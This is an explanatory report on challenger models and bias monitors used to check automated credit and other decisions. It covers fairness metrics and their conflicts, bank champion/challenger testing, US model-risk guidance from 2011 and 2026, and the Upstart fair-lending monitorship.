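# Challenger models and bias monitors as checks on automated decisions

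## What the two checks are and how to tell whether they work

A challenger model and a bias monitor are automatic checks on a model that makes or guides decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which benefit claims go to an investigator or which brain scan a radiologist reads first. The model whose output decides the case is the primary model, which banks call the champion. A challenger model is a second model run on the same cases to expose the primary model's errors or to show that a better model exists. A bias monitor repeatedly measures, while the system is in use, whether decisions or errors differ between groups of people. Organisations use these checks because they make far more automated decisions than their staff could review.

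### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies for a $12,000 car loan. The lender's primary model uses her credit file to estimate a 14% chance that she will default. The lender refuses anyone above 12%, so it refuses her. It also runs her application through a challenger, a second model that a different team built with bank-account data added, and this model's estimate is 9%. She would have got the loan if the lender had used the challenger to decide, but she isn't told this. The lender is only shadow running the challenger, which means that it feeds live cases to the model and stores the estimates without acting on them.

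The bias monitor, by contrast, adds her refusal to her group's total at the end of the month and compares that group's approvals with another group's. It counts her refusal the same way whether or not it was a mistake. The challenger can reach a different decision on her file and a thousand others without revealing that most of the refusals fell on one group.

Neither check has access to the outcome label, which here would show whether the rejected applicant would have repaid and so settle the matter. The label becomes available after months or years for approved borrowers, but it will never exist for her because the lender turned her down.

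### Two jobs for a challenger

The lender can treat the disagreement over her application as a reason to doubt that one decision and pass her file to a loan officer. Or it can pool thousands of such cases, wait to learn which loans were repaid, and work out whether the challenger predicts repayment better overall. If so, the challenger should replace the primary model.

*AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit-scoring system for small Malaysian businesses that uses both arrangements. Retrained challengers run in parallel with the current model, and when one consistently does better, the system notifies bank officers, who review the results and promote it. Separately, an older scorecard based on credit-bureau records and a newer model based on cash flow each rate every applicant, and the system uses whichever rating shows the higher risk. This second arrangement changes individual decisions with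 no human involved, and because the higher-risk rating always prevails, a disagreement can only count against the applicant.

A challenger model can be used to flag doubtful decisions or to replace the primary model. To flag doubtful decisions, it has to make its errors on different cases from the primary model, but it can be somewhat less accurate and still be useful. A replacement has to be better than the primary model, though it can fail on the same hard cases.

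Disagreement between models can also be too common to justify a review every time. In a field experiment on selective college admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) compared two models that scored the same applicants. The models put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the score range, although neither model was more lenient overall. They disagreed least about the clearest admissions and rejections, and most in the middle of the range, where most applicants sat. Disagreement therefore does pick out borderline cases, but a reviewer who opened every file that the models put in different tenths would read nearly three quarters of them. A usable alarm needs a stricter trigger, such as two scores on opposite sides of the cut-off.

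### Three measures of a gap between groups

The table below follows 1,000 applicants from each of two invented groups. It shows whether the refused applicants would have repaid a loan, which no lender knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved, would repay | 840 | 680 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 80 |
| Refused, would repay | 60 | 120 |
| Refused, would default | 60 | 120 |

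A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive a given decision. Here the approval rates are 88% and 76%. The selection-rate gap, also called the demographic parity difference, is the difference between them, 12 percentage points. The selection-rate ratio, also called the disparate impact ratio, is 76 divided by 88, or 0.86.

The error-rate gap is the difference between groups in how often the lender makes a given type of mistake. Among people who would repay, the lender refuses 60 of 900 in group A (6.7%) and 120 of 800 in group B (15%), a gap of 8.3 percentage points in wrongful refusals. Among people who would default, it wrongly approves 40% in both groups, so the gap in wrongful approvals is zero.

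Whether the monitor flags this lender depends on which measure it uses. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, gives the usual conventions as a gap in approval rates under 0.1 or a ratio of at least 0.8. The lender fails the first and passes the second, although good borrowers in group B are more than twice as likely as those in group A to be wrongly refused. If the monitor compares refusals instead of approvals, group B's rate is double group A's and the ratio looks far worse. The 0.8 threshold comes from a US employment guideline, and Narla notes that US credit law does not adopt it.

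A ratio can also improve for bad reasons. Narla applied a standard correction, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, to a model of defaults on Lending Club loans. Before the correction, the model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to equal. The corrected model reached that ratio by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4%, when the true default rate was 20%. Some of that increase came from a change in what the cut-offs were meant to optimise, but a monitor that reported only the ratio would have counted the correction as a success and missed the increase.

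### Why the measures conflict

It would be natural to ask the lender to close every gap at once. When the groups differ in their underlying rates, arithmetic usually forbids it. The result comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of risk scores for criminal defendants. In loan terms, let p be the share of a group that would default, and let precision be the share of refused applicants who would in fact have defaulted. Then

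wrongful-refusal rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − missed-default rate)

In the table, precision is 50% and the missed-default rate is 40% for both groups, so the middle term is 1 and the last is 0.6. For Group A, where 10% would default, the result is 0.1/0.9 × 0.6, or 6.7%. For Group B, where 20% would default, it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.6, or 15%. Only p differs between the two calculations, so the lender cannot equalise both kinds of error as long as precision is equal in both groups.

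Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With rates that far apart, a score cannot meet Northpointe's standard and also give Black and White defendants who do not reoffend the same chance of being rated high-risk.

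Selection rates have the same problem. A group's refusal rate is p times the share of defaulters refused, plus (1 − p) times the share of repayers refused. If both groups have identical error rates, their refusal rates will still differ whenever p does, unless the model refuses defaulters and repayers equally often, which would make it useless. If the lender in the table cut group B's wrongful refusals to 6.7% and kept everything else the same, it would still refuse about 17% of group B against 12% of group A, so someone has to decide beforehand which gap matters.

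The available data often determine which measure a bias monitor can use. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that error rates require reliable outcome labels, while selection rates require none, which helps explain why many legal and professional frameworks use selection rates. A lender can immediately compute the gap in approval rates between groups, but to compute the gap in wrongful refusals it would need to know which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

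### When the lender does not know who is in which group

Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, therefore estimates it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), as described in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname. It multiplies each group's share by the fraction of that group's population living in the applicant's area, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group, which is false wherever relatives live near each other. *STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of 15% on Florida voter records. Such errors mix members of different groups under the same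 label. If a fifth of the people labelled B in the table really belonged to A, and the lender approved them at A's rate, the measured gap would shrink from 12 points to 9.6. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that this shrinkage occurs even when the labels are mostly accurate, and that the measured gap can also be too large when the errors are correlated with neighbourhood wealth.

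### Catches, false alarms and shared errors

A check can fail by missing an error or by raising a false alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It counted the dangerous images that a monitor rejected, the dangerous ones it let through and the safe ones it rejected. The same counts can be made for loan decisions. The table below assumes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, with a primary model and a challenger that are each wrong 1,000 times and whose errors are independent.

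| | Challenger disagrees (alarm) | Challenger agrees (no alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model wrong | 900 catches | 100 shared errors |
| Primary model right | 900 false alarms | 8,100 correct and unflagged |

The catch rate is the share of the primary model's errors that the check flags, here 90%. A false alarm is a flag on a correct decision. A shared error is a case that both models get wrong in the same way, so the check doesn't flag it. For a bias monitor, the rows become "a real disparity exists" and "no real disparity exists", and the catch rate is the share of real disparities that it flags. Setting the monitor to flag smaller gaps catches more real disparities but also causes more false alarms from chance variation.

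When two models disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is wrong, so each false alarm is an error by the challenger. If catches outnumber false alarms, the challenger is more accurate and the lender should probably make it the primary model. A challenger kept as a check because it is less accurate will raise more false alarms than it makes catches, and the people who review its alarms should expect that.

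The 90% catch rate depends on the two models' errors being unrelated, which is hard to believe when both were built for the same task. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same California house-price data and compared their errors. The errors of every pair were positively correlated. Three of the models, including two common methods built from decision trees, had strongly correlated errors by the usual threshold of 0.7. House prices are not loan decisions, but if the errors in the table had a correlation of 0.7, shared errors would rise from 100 to 730 and the catch rate would fall from 90% to 27%. The two models would also agree on about 95% of cases instead of 82%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

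### Four questions to ask of any check

A check cannot detect a failure that leaves no trace in the data it receives. Dario and colleagues added fog and blur to their runway images but left the records of the aircraft's position unchanged, so a monitor that reads only position cannot detect the damage. A monitor of approval rates likewise cannot detect wrongful refusals. A challenger cannot detect errors in the outcome labels, because it learned from the same labels as the model it checks.

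A check should be independent of what it checks, and using a different algorithm or a different set of inputs may not be enough. Li and colleagues built eight versions of one model, each with a different input removed, and the errors of all eight were still moderately to strongly correlated. Reviewers need independence too. US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

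A bias monitor needs enough data on each group it compares. Narla's test data on COMPAS included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model's error-rate gap was 1.000, the largest possible value, when those groups were counted, and 0.296 when they were left out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a "no-power zone" in which a group is too small for any test to establish unfairness. If a monitor reports no significant gap for such a group, that is very little evidence that the group is treated fairly.

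*Must anyone act on the alarm?* The Malaysian system notifies bank officers when a challenger does better, but they can leave the old model in place. The law sometimes creates pressure to act, but that pressure has weakened in US lending. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that a rule effective July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, without proof of intent. A lender whose monitor finds a 12-point gap in approvals now has less legal reason to act on it.

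## Bank credit models and the second model run beside them

Banks were testing challengers on borrowers decades before their credit departments began using machine learning. According to FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, the credit-scoring company launched its own system for such tests in the mid-1980s, and lenders now use it worldwide. In a bank, the challenger is usually a candidate to replace the primary model, so the bank has to work out which is better. This is hard because a bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them.

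### How a bank builds and tests a challenger

The bank first decides how the challenger should differ from the primary model. It can keep the data and change the algorithm, for instance by replacing a points-based scorecard with a machine-learning model made of many small decision trees. It can keep the algorithm and add data, such as bank-account transactions. It can also build a simpler model, a short formula that a loan officer could check by hand, to test whether the primary model's complexity improves its predictions. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the usual hope that complex models will lead to fewer mistaken refusals and fewer loans to people who cannot repay. FinRegLab also expects such models to need new methods of governance and validation.

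FICO describes a challenger as the current strategy with one change. This design suits a bank that wants to know why the challenger performed better, but it is much less suited to catching errors. Li and colleagues found that near-identical models tend to share errors.

The bank also has to choose the challenger's cut-off. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a main US bank regulator, describes how banks set cut-offs according to how much risk they will accept. A challenger with a stricter cut-off will usually show fewer defaults even if it ranks applicants no better, so a fair comparison needs cut-offs that approve the same number of applicants under both models.

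The bank next runs the challenger on past applications from, say, two years ago, using only what it knew about each applicant at the time, and compares the scores with what happened to the loans. The applications should come from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. FICO calls this step simulation and treats it as a way to see whether a challenger is worth a live test. It can't show much more than that, because the old files record repayment only for people the bank approved.

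FICO's account goes straight from simulation to live decisions, but a cautious bank first runs the challenger in shadow for some weeks. This exposes faults that don't show up in tidy historical data, such as a field that arrives empty from one branch, an income figure in the wrong units, or a score that takes ten seconds when the website allows two. The bank can also count how often the two models disagree on current applicants.

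After that the challenger decides some real applications. FICO puts the challenger's share below 10%, to limit the damage if it performs badly. The bank should select those applications at random. If it tried the challenger only in one prosperous region, the region's repayment record would make the challenger look better than it is.

The last step is deciding whether the challenger replaces the champion. Under FICO's rule, a challenger that shows "clear gains" becomes the new champion, but the rule doesn't specify how large the gains must be, on which measure, or after how long. A bank should write down these criteria before the test starts, because a team that has spent a year on a challenger will probably find some measure on which it does better. The criteria can include more than predicting default. Some lenders look for a challenger that predicts about as well as the champion and narrows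 the gaps between groups. The next section describes this search at the lender Upstart.

### The applicants whom only the challenger would approve

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan in one month. The primary model and the challenger would each approve 6,000 of them, and 5,400 people are on both lists. The bank lends to the 6,000 on the primary model's list and waits to see who defaults.

| Who would approve | Applicants | Default rate | Defaults |
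|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 5,400 | 4% | 216 |
| Primary model only | 600 | 9% | 54 |
| Challenger only | 600 | unknown | unknown |
| Neither model | 3,400 | unknown | unknown |

The primary model's list produces 270 defaults, a rate of 4.5%. The challenger's list would produce the same 216 defaults from the shared borrowers, plus however many occurred among the 600 people whom only the challenger would approve. If x is the default rate in that group, then

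challenger's default rate = (216 + 600x) / 6,000 = 3.6% + x/10

The models tie when x, the default rate among the 600 people to whom the bank never lent, is 9%. If x is 5%, the challenger's default rate is 4.1% and the bank should want to switch. If x is 13%, the challenger's rate is 4.9% and switching would be a mistake. The choice depends only on x, because the 5,400 shared borrowers add the same number of defaults under both models.

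Comparing the models only on loans the bank made can make the challenger look better than it is. The challenger would have approved 5,400 of those 6,000 borrowers, and those 5,400 defaulted at a rate of 4%, compared with 4.5% for the primary model. But the challenger's rate is lower because it rejected 600 people, and the comparison doesn't include anyone it would have approved in their place.

The 9% default rate shows that the challenger has some ability to spot risk, since the borrowers it would have refused defaulted more than twice as often as the rest. It doesn't show that the challenger is better than the primary model, which refused 600 people whom the challenger would have approved and may have been just as right about them. When two models are equally good, the people approved by only one of them, whichever it is, default more often than the people approved by both. Two equally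 good models could therefore produce exactly the table above, with 9% in the empty cell.

Lenders have cheap ways to guess how refused applicants would have behaved as borrowers. They can look in credit-bureau records for those who borrowed elsewhere, though these people passed another lender's test and may have borrowed on different terms. They can also estimate this behavior from approved applicants who resemble the refused ones, a method known as reject inference. This method assumes that the two groups differ only in ways recorded in the data, and a bank cannot check that without lending to some of the people it refused.

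### Lending by lottery

The direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people whom only the challenger would approve. The bank draws 60 of these 600 people by lottery, and their repayment records supply the missing outcome data for this group. If loan officers instead picked the 60 most promising applicants, those borrowers would default less often than the other 540 would have, and the challenger would look better than it is.

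Many banks have already lent to some applicants their model refused, because staff sometimes override it. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to track how such overrides turn out. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model's decisions, is often a sign that the model needs work. But staff choose these applicants for a reason, so tracking their loans can't replace a test that approves refused applicants at random.

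Sixty loans are too few to estimate the default rate precisely. If five default, the observed rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. If the bank keeps the lottery going for a year with the same number of applicants each month, it will have 720 such loans and can estimate a true rate of 5% to within about 1.6 percentage points. The lottery would also add about three defaults a month if the true rate is 5%, or about eight if it is 13%.

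A live split also provides this information. If the challenger decides a random 10% of applications, it handles 1,000 people a month and approves 600, including 60 whom the primary model would have refused. But it also refuses 60 people whom the primary model would have approved, and at a 9% default rate about 55 of them would have repaid. A lottery does not deny those people loans. The advantage of the live split is that it tests the challenger as a working system with real customers and staff.

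Whichever method the bank uses, it should compare only the borrowers on whom the models disagreed. If x really is 5%, then after a year of the live split, the default rate would be about 4.1% among all the challenger's borrowers and about 4.5% among all the primary model's. That difference of 0.4 points has a margin of error of about 0.5 points, so the bank still could not tell which model was better. Leaving out the borrowers both models would approve, who add only noise, would give 5% against 9%, a difference of 4 points with a margin of error under 2. This comparison requires both models' scores for every applicant, which is a good reason to continue shadow running throughout the live test.

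The bank should also make loans to a few of the 3,400 people whom both models would refuse. Both models probably learned from borrowers whom an earlier model approved, so this group may include good customers whom neither has learned to recognise, and disagreements between the two will not reveal them. The bank could pick one in a hundred at random, or 34 a month. When it combines these loans with the others, it has to weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a borrower from this group counts as 100 people and one from the challenger-only group counts as ten.

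These checks are slow because a three-year loan can take three years to show its final outcome. In that time the bank may face drift, a change in who applies or in how their circumstances relate to repayment. For models with long horizons, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended early-warning measures that start soon after a model goes into use, but added that these do not replace a full comparison of forecasts with outcomes. In lending, a missed first payment would be a natural early-warning measure.

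### How often a bank's challenger catches an error

Very little published evidence shows how many bad loans or mistaken refusals challenger models catch. FICO gives one figure from a named bank, a 50% increase in efficiency at Canada's BMO, which it credits partly to the habit of testing challengers. That figure doesn't measure how many errors the challengers found. US regulators have not asked for such figures either. Their 2011 guidance and its 2026 replacement both discuss comparing models, but neither tells banks to calculate a catch rate.

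Half of the calculation needs no experiment. In the example, the primary model approved 270 people who went on to default, and the challenger would have refused 54 of them, a catch rate of 20% for bad approvals. Refusing 600 of the 6,000 at random would have caught 10%, so the challenger did twice as well as chance. The other 216 defaults are shared errors, although some are surely bad luck that no model could have predicted, such as a borrower losing a job the month after the loan.

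The false alarms are more discouraging. Of the 600 approvals the challenger objected to, 546 went to people who repaid. A loan officer who reviewed all 600 files would be looking for about one future defaulter in every eleven. The challenger's catch rate is also far below the 90% that independent errors would give. The example is not pessimistic, since the two models agree on 88% of applicants and the challenger's objections pick out riskier borrowers.

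The bank cannot calculate a catch rate for mistaken refusals without a lottery. It would need to know how many good risks were among the 600 people whom only the challenger would approve, and how many were among the 3,400 whom both models refused.

### What US regulators asked for in 2011

The 2011 guidance, known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, set the standard for these checks in American banking for fifteen years. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC said depends on incentives, competence and influence. They suggested testing influence by looking for a record of cases in which the bank changed a model because of a review. By that test, a bank that has validated 200 models without changing any has good reason to doubt its reviewers.

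A challenger model was a form of benchmarking, the comparison of a model's inputs and outputs with those of an alternative. The alternative could be a vendor's model, one from an industry consortium or data from a credit bureau. When the two differed, the bank was supposed to investigate the source of the difference and whether it was within the expected range. The regulators did not assume that the primary model was at fault, since the benchmark is only another prediction. They also wrote that a close match counts in a model's favour but should not give the bank "a false degree of comfort".

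For replacements, they described "parallel outcomes analysis", in which a bank tests both the old and the adjusted model against actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the old one. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* handbook told examiners to determine whether banks validated redeveloped models before using them. This doesn't solve the problem of the 600 unseen applicants, because a bank can run a parallel analysis entirely on loans that the old model approved.

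The regulators observed in their guidance that managers who use a model will complain when it hurts their results but are less likely to question one that favours them. These managers may even conclude that the model carries little risk because its answers look good for the bank.

### JPMorgan's two risk figures

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was breaching its limits on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day on all but the worst few days. The office held a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. At the end of the month it switched to a new VaR model, which cut the figure roughly in half. In April JPMorgan reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. The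 position lost more than $6 billion that year.

JPMorgan's own task force reported its findings in January 2013. Some staff had thought the old model too conservative, so they expected the new one to produce a lower figure. The new model ran on spreadsheets that an employee updated by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as intended. This error lowered the volatility estimate and therefore the VaR. *Model Risk Governance*, a set of lecture slides by Osterrieder, describes the episode more harshly, saying that traders changed a model to reduce the risk they reported.

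On either account, the bank had two figures for the same positions, one about twice the other, and it relied on the lower one without finding the cause of the gap. SR 11-7 was already in force and called for banks to investigate exactly this kind of discrepancy. The case concerns trading risk, not loans, and VaR models are easier to check than credit models because each day's profit or loss provides a new outcome to test them against. The bank failed in its response to the discrepancy, and the people best placed to question the new, lower figure were those it gave more room under their limits.

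### The lighter guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is shorter and less demanding. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They kept effective challenge, with much the same three ingredients. They also kept the advice to consider risk across all of a bank's models, including the problem of shared errors, where common data or assumptions could make several models fail at once.

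The 2011 guidance made benchmarking part of the ongoing monitoring of a model. The 2026 guidance mentions it once, as an example of an assessment that may be more practical than a theoretical review for some models. The example is reasonable, since nobody can inspect the theory behind a model made of a thousand decision trees, and comparing it with another model is one of the few checks available. But the 2026 guidance omits the instruction to investigate discrepancies, the warning about false comfort, the parallel test of old and new models, and the review of every model at least once a year.

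The regulators also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank has no challenger for its main credit model now has little basis for criticizing the bank unless the examiner can point to unsafe practice or a breach of the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin withdrew the examiners' handbook at the same time, along with a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

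The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The regulators called them "novel and rapidly evolving" and said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, so the exclusion hardly affects ordinary credit scores. It does matter if a bank uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements or to check another model's decisions. A later section discusses the second use.

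Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the exclusion in an August letter to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. It argued that the guidance now covers familiar statistical models but exempts the systems with the greatest and least understood risks. It also said that regulators had used complexity as one of their reasons for the exclusion, although SR 11-7 treated complexity as a reason for more scrutiny. That is a fair reading of the 2011 text, which lists complexity and uncertainty about inputs among the factors that increase model risk.

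The defence of regulatory silence on generative AI is that detailed rules would be out of date before banks put them into effect. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance but argues that banks must face its risks regardless. Under SR 26-2, banks should use their existing risk management for tools outside its scope. Fast change is a reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but it is a weaker reason to drop a principle as general as effective challenge, which would apply to a language model as well as to a scorecard.

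### The "super intelligence" framework and its critics

The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on November 4 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order from that autumn, the framework uses "super intelligence" as a new name for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. It covers credit decisions among other uses and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers other systems.

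The most useful idea in the OCC's framework is to rank systems by the damage they could do rather than by how advanced they are. A simple rule-based program with authority to move money could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Systems that could do more harm may warrant more independent validation and closer human oversight. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This matters for challenger models because a second model can match the first on average and still disagree about the few cases where an error would do the most harm.

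Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework uses the verb "may" throughout. A bank's lawyers will still read it to learn what an examiner might ask.

Better Markets objected to the OCC's framework within three weeks, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It mainly complained that the framework does not address the risk that a model will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. It also said that the OCC left out the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and that the framework was inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk.

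The second and third complaints are partly right. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework mentions boards and senior managers only to say that they may set a risk appetite for these systems and name the executives accountable for them. Better Markets wants them to be required to do so. The provision also fits poorly with the instructions that examiners should not treat the technology as a separate risk category and that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it, though it does not strictly contradict them.

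The OCC acknowledges that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain but says that banks' legal duties have not changed. Banks must still give refused applicants the specific reasons, and Better Markets argues that lenders should not use a model that can't supply them. A different result from a challenger model can cast doubt on a refusal, but it doesn't give the bank a reason to pass on to the applicant. Better Markets has also called for independent audits of lending models, in which people the bank does not employ would do at least some of the checking.

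## Upstart's lending model and the search for a less discriminatory alternative

Upstart's software prices and approves personal loans for banks. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders such as Upstart could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges by using education data. Upstart disputed this, but after further pressure from senators and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, it agreed in December 2020 to appoint an independent monitor jointly with the two groups. They chose Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, which brought in outside statisticians and machine-learning specialists and published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024).

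The second report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), describes how Upstart reaches a decision. A machine-learning model predicts how likely an applicant is to default and how likely she is to repay early, which costs investors interest they expected to earn. A pricing program turns those predictions into an annual interest rate. Upstart refuses her if that rate is above the maximum at every bank whose basic requirements she meets.

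Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where one minority group made up at least 80% of students had the same average as other colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so its results don't show whether the old grouping had hurt anyone.

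### Looking for proxies

US law generally forbids lenders from using race in a credit model, and it treats a variable that merely stands in for race the same way. Relman Colfax defined such a variable, or "close proxy", as one whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic.

To look for proxies, the firm trained simple models to predict each borrower's race from Upstart's inputs. If the inputs were proxies for race, these models would do much better than guesses based only on the size of each group. The firm later did the same for sex and age. It scored the predictions with F1, which combines how often a model is right when it assigns someone to a group with the share of the group's members it correctly identifies. A perfect score is 1.

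| Characteristic guessed | From group sizes alone | Linear model with Upstart's inputs | Decision-tree model with Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax judged the gains for race and sex too small to matter. It also ranked the inputs by how much each revealed about race and sex, and none reached the usual warning level for either.

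Age was different because many credit variables, such as how long someone has had an account, measure time. The firm therefore retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without the suspect inputs. If everyone in the data is under 62, an input can't help by revealing who is 62 or older. The inputs still made a small but statistically significant difference, so the firm concluded that they were not working solely as proxies for age. Upstart documented its practice of capping time-based inputs, which treats all values above a limit the same, and later agreed to lower some of the caps.

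These tests leave room for doubt. Upstart's model combines inputs internally, and Relman Colfax could not check whether any combination acted as a proxy. The race labels were estimated from surnames and addresses, so a model could score badly partly because the labels were wrong. Relman Colfax also did not say how large a gain in F1 would be worrying, and the rise for sex, from 0.649 to 0.748, may not be trivial.

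### Approvals and interest rates

Relman Colfax next compared outcomes between groups. For approvals, it used the selection-rate ratio and set the warning threshold at 0.90 instead of the usual 0.8, reasoning that a lender can change an automated model and predict the effect more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test. The firm did not control for credit history or income, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory substitute.

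In the first quarter of 2021, the approval-rate ratio for Black applicants compared with non-Hispanic White applicants was below 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants did at least as well as their comparison groups. The ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90 in the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. The public reports don't give the exact figures. Relman Colfax stressed that a low ratio does not prove a violation and that it had often found low ratios in other lenders' models.

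For interest rates, the firm divided the gap between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation of rates among all applicants, and set the warning threshold at 0.30. Black, Hispanic and female applicants all faced somewhat higher rates, but none of the gaps crossed the threshold. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), both the advocacy group and Upstart overstated this result as a finding of no pricing disparities. If rates had a standard deviation of six percentage points, for example, a group could pay 1.8 points more on average without crossing the threshold.

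A bank with a low maximum rate refuses risky applicants whom another bank would accept at a high price, so the same model can produce a gap in approvals at the first bank and a gap in prices at the second. Relman Colfax's 2021 test used the rules of the partner bank with the highest maximum rate. That choice should have made the approval gap look smaller, which makes the finding for Black applicants more convincing.

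### The search and its two candidates

Because the ratio was low, Relman Colfax's own method required it to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that meets the same business need with smaller differences between groups. The search followed the effects test in US lending law, also known as the disparate-impact test, which has three parts: whether a practice burdens a protected group more than others, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory practice would serve that need.

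A less discriminatory alternative is a challenger, but it has to be fairer than the primary model instead of more accurate. The firm built a copy of Upstart's model, removed different combinations of inputs, and adjusted the settings that control training. It then measured each new version's accuracy and the gaps between groups. The firm used the race labels to choose between versions, but no version used race to score an applicant.

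A candidate could not be meaningfully less accurate than the current model, push another group's ratio below 0.90, or lower a ratio that was already below that threshold. The threshold also allowed large improvements for one group that came with small declines for another. In the firm's invented example, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The firm could accept that model, but a rule against any decline would exclude it.

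The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), focuses on two candidate models. It measures accuracy with Upstart's confidential error score, which covers both default and early repayment. A lower score means a more accurate model.

| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
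| Approval ratio for Black applicants | higher | higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | up 3.7% | up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | down 3.6% | down 12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either alternative model would directly increase its revenue, while the banks and investors who bear the losses could expect less profit. But the profit figures are calculated as if the current model's predictions were true, so a loan that an alternative prices differently tends to count as a mistake. Relman Colfax had evidence that the current model predicted too many defaults.

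The firm also tested how well each model identified people who would default, ignoring early repayment. Model 2 did as well as the current model at every level of risk, which suggests that its extra error came mostly from predicting early repayment. That weakens the worry that a fairer model would harm borrowers by giving them loans they can't repay. Model 4 missed more of the people who defaulted, although a larger share of those it flagged did default. Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2 and would not have recommended Model 4.

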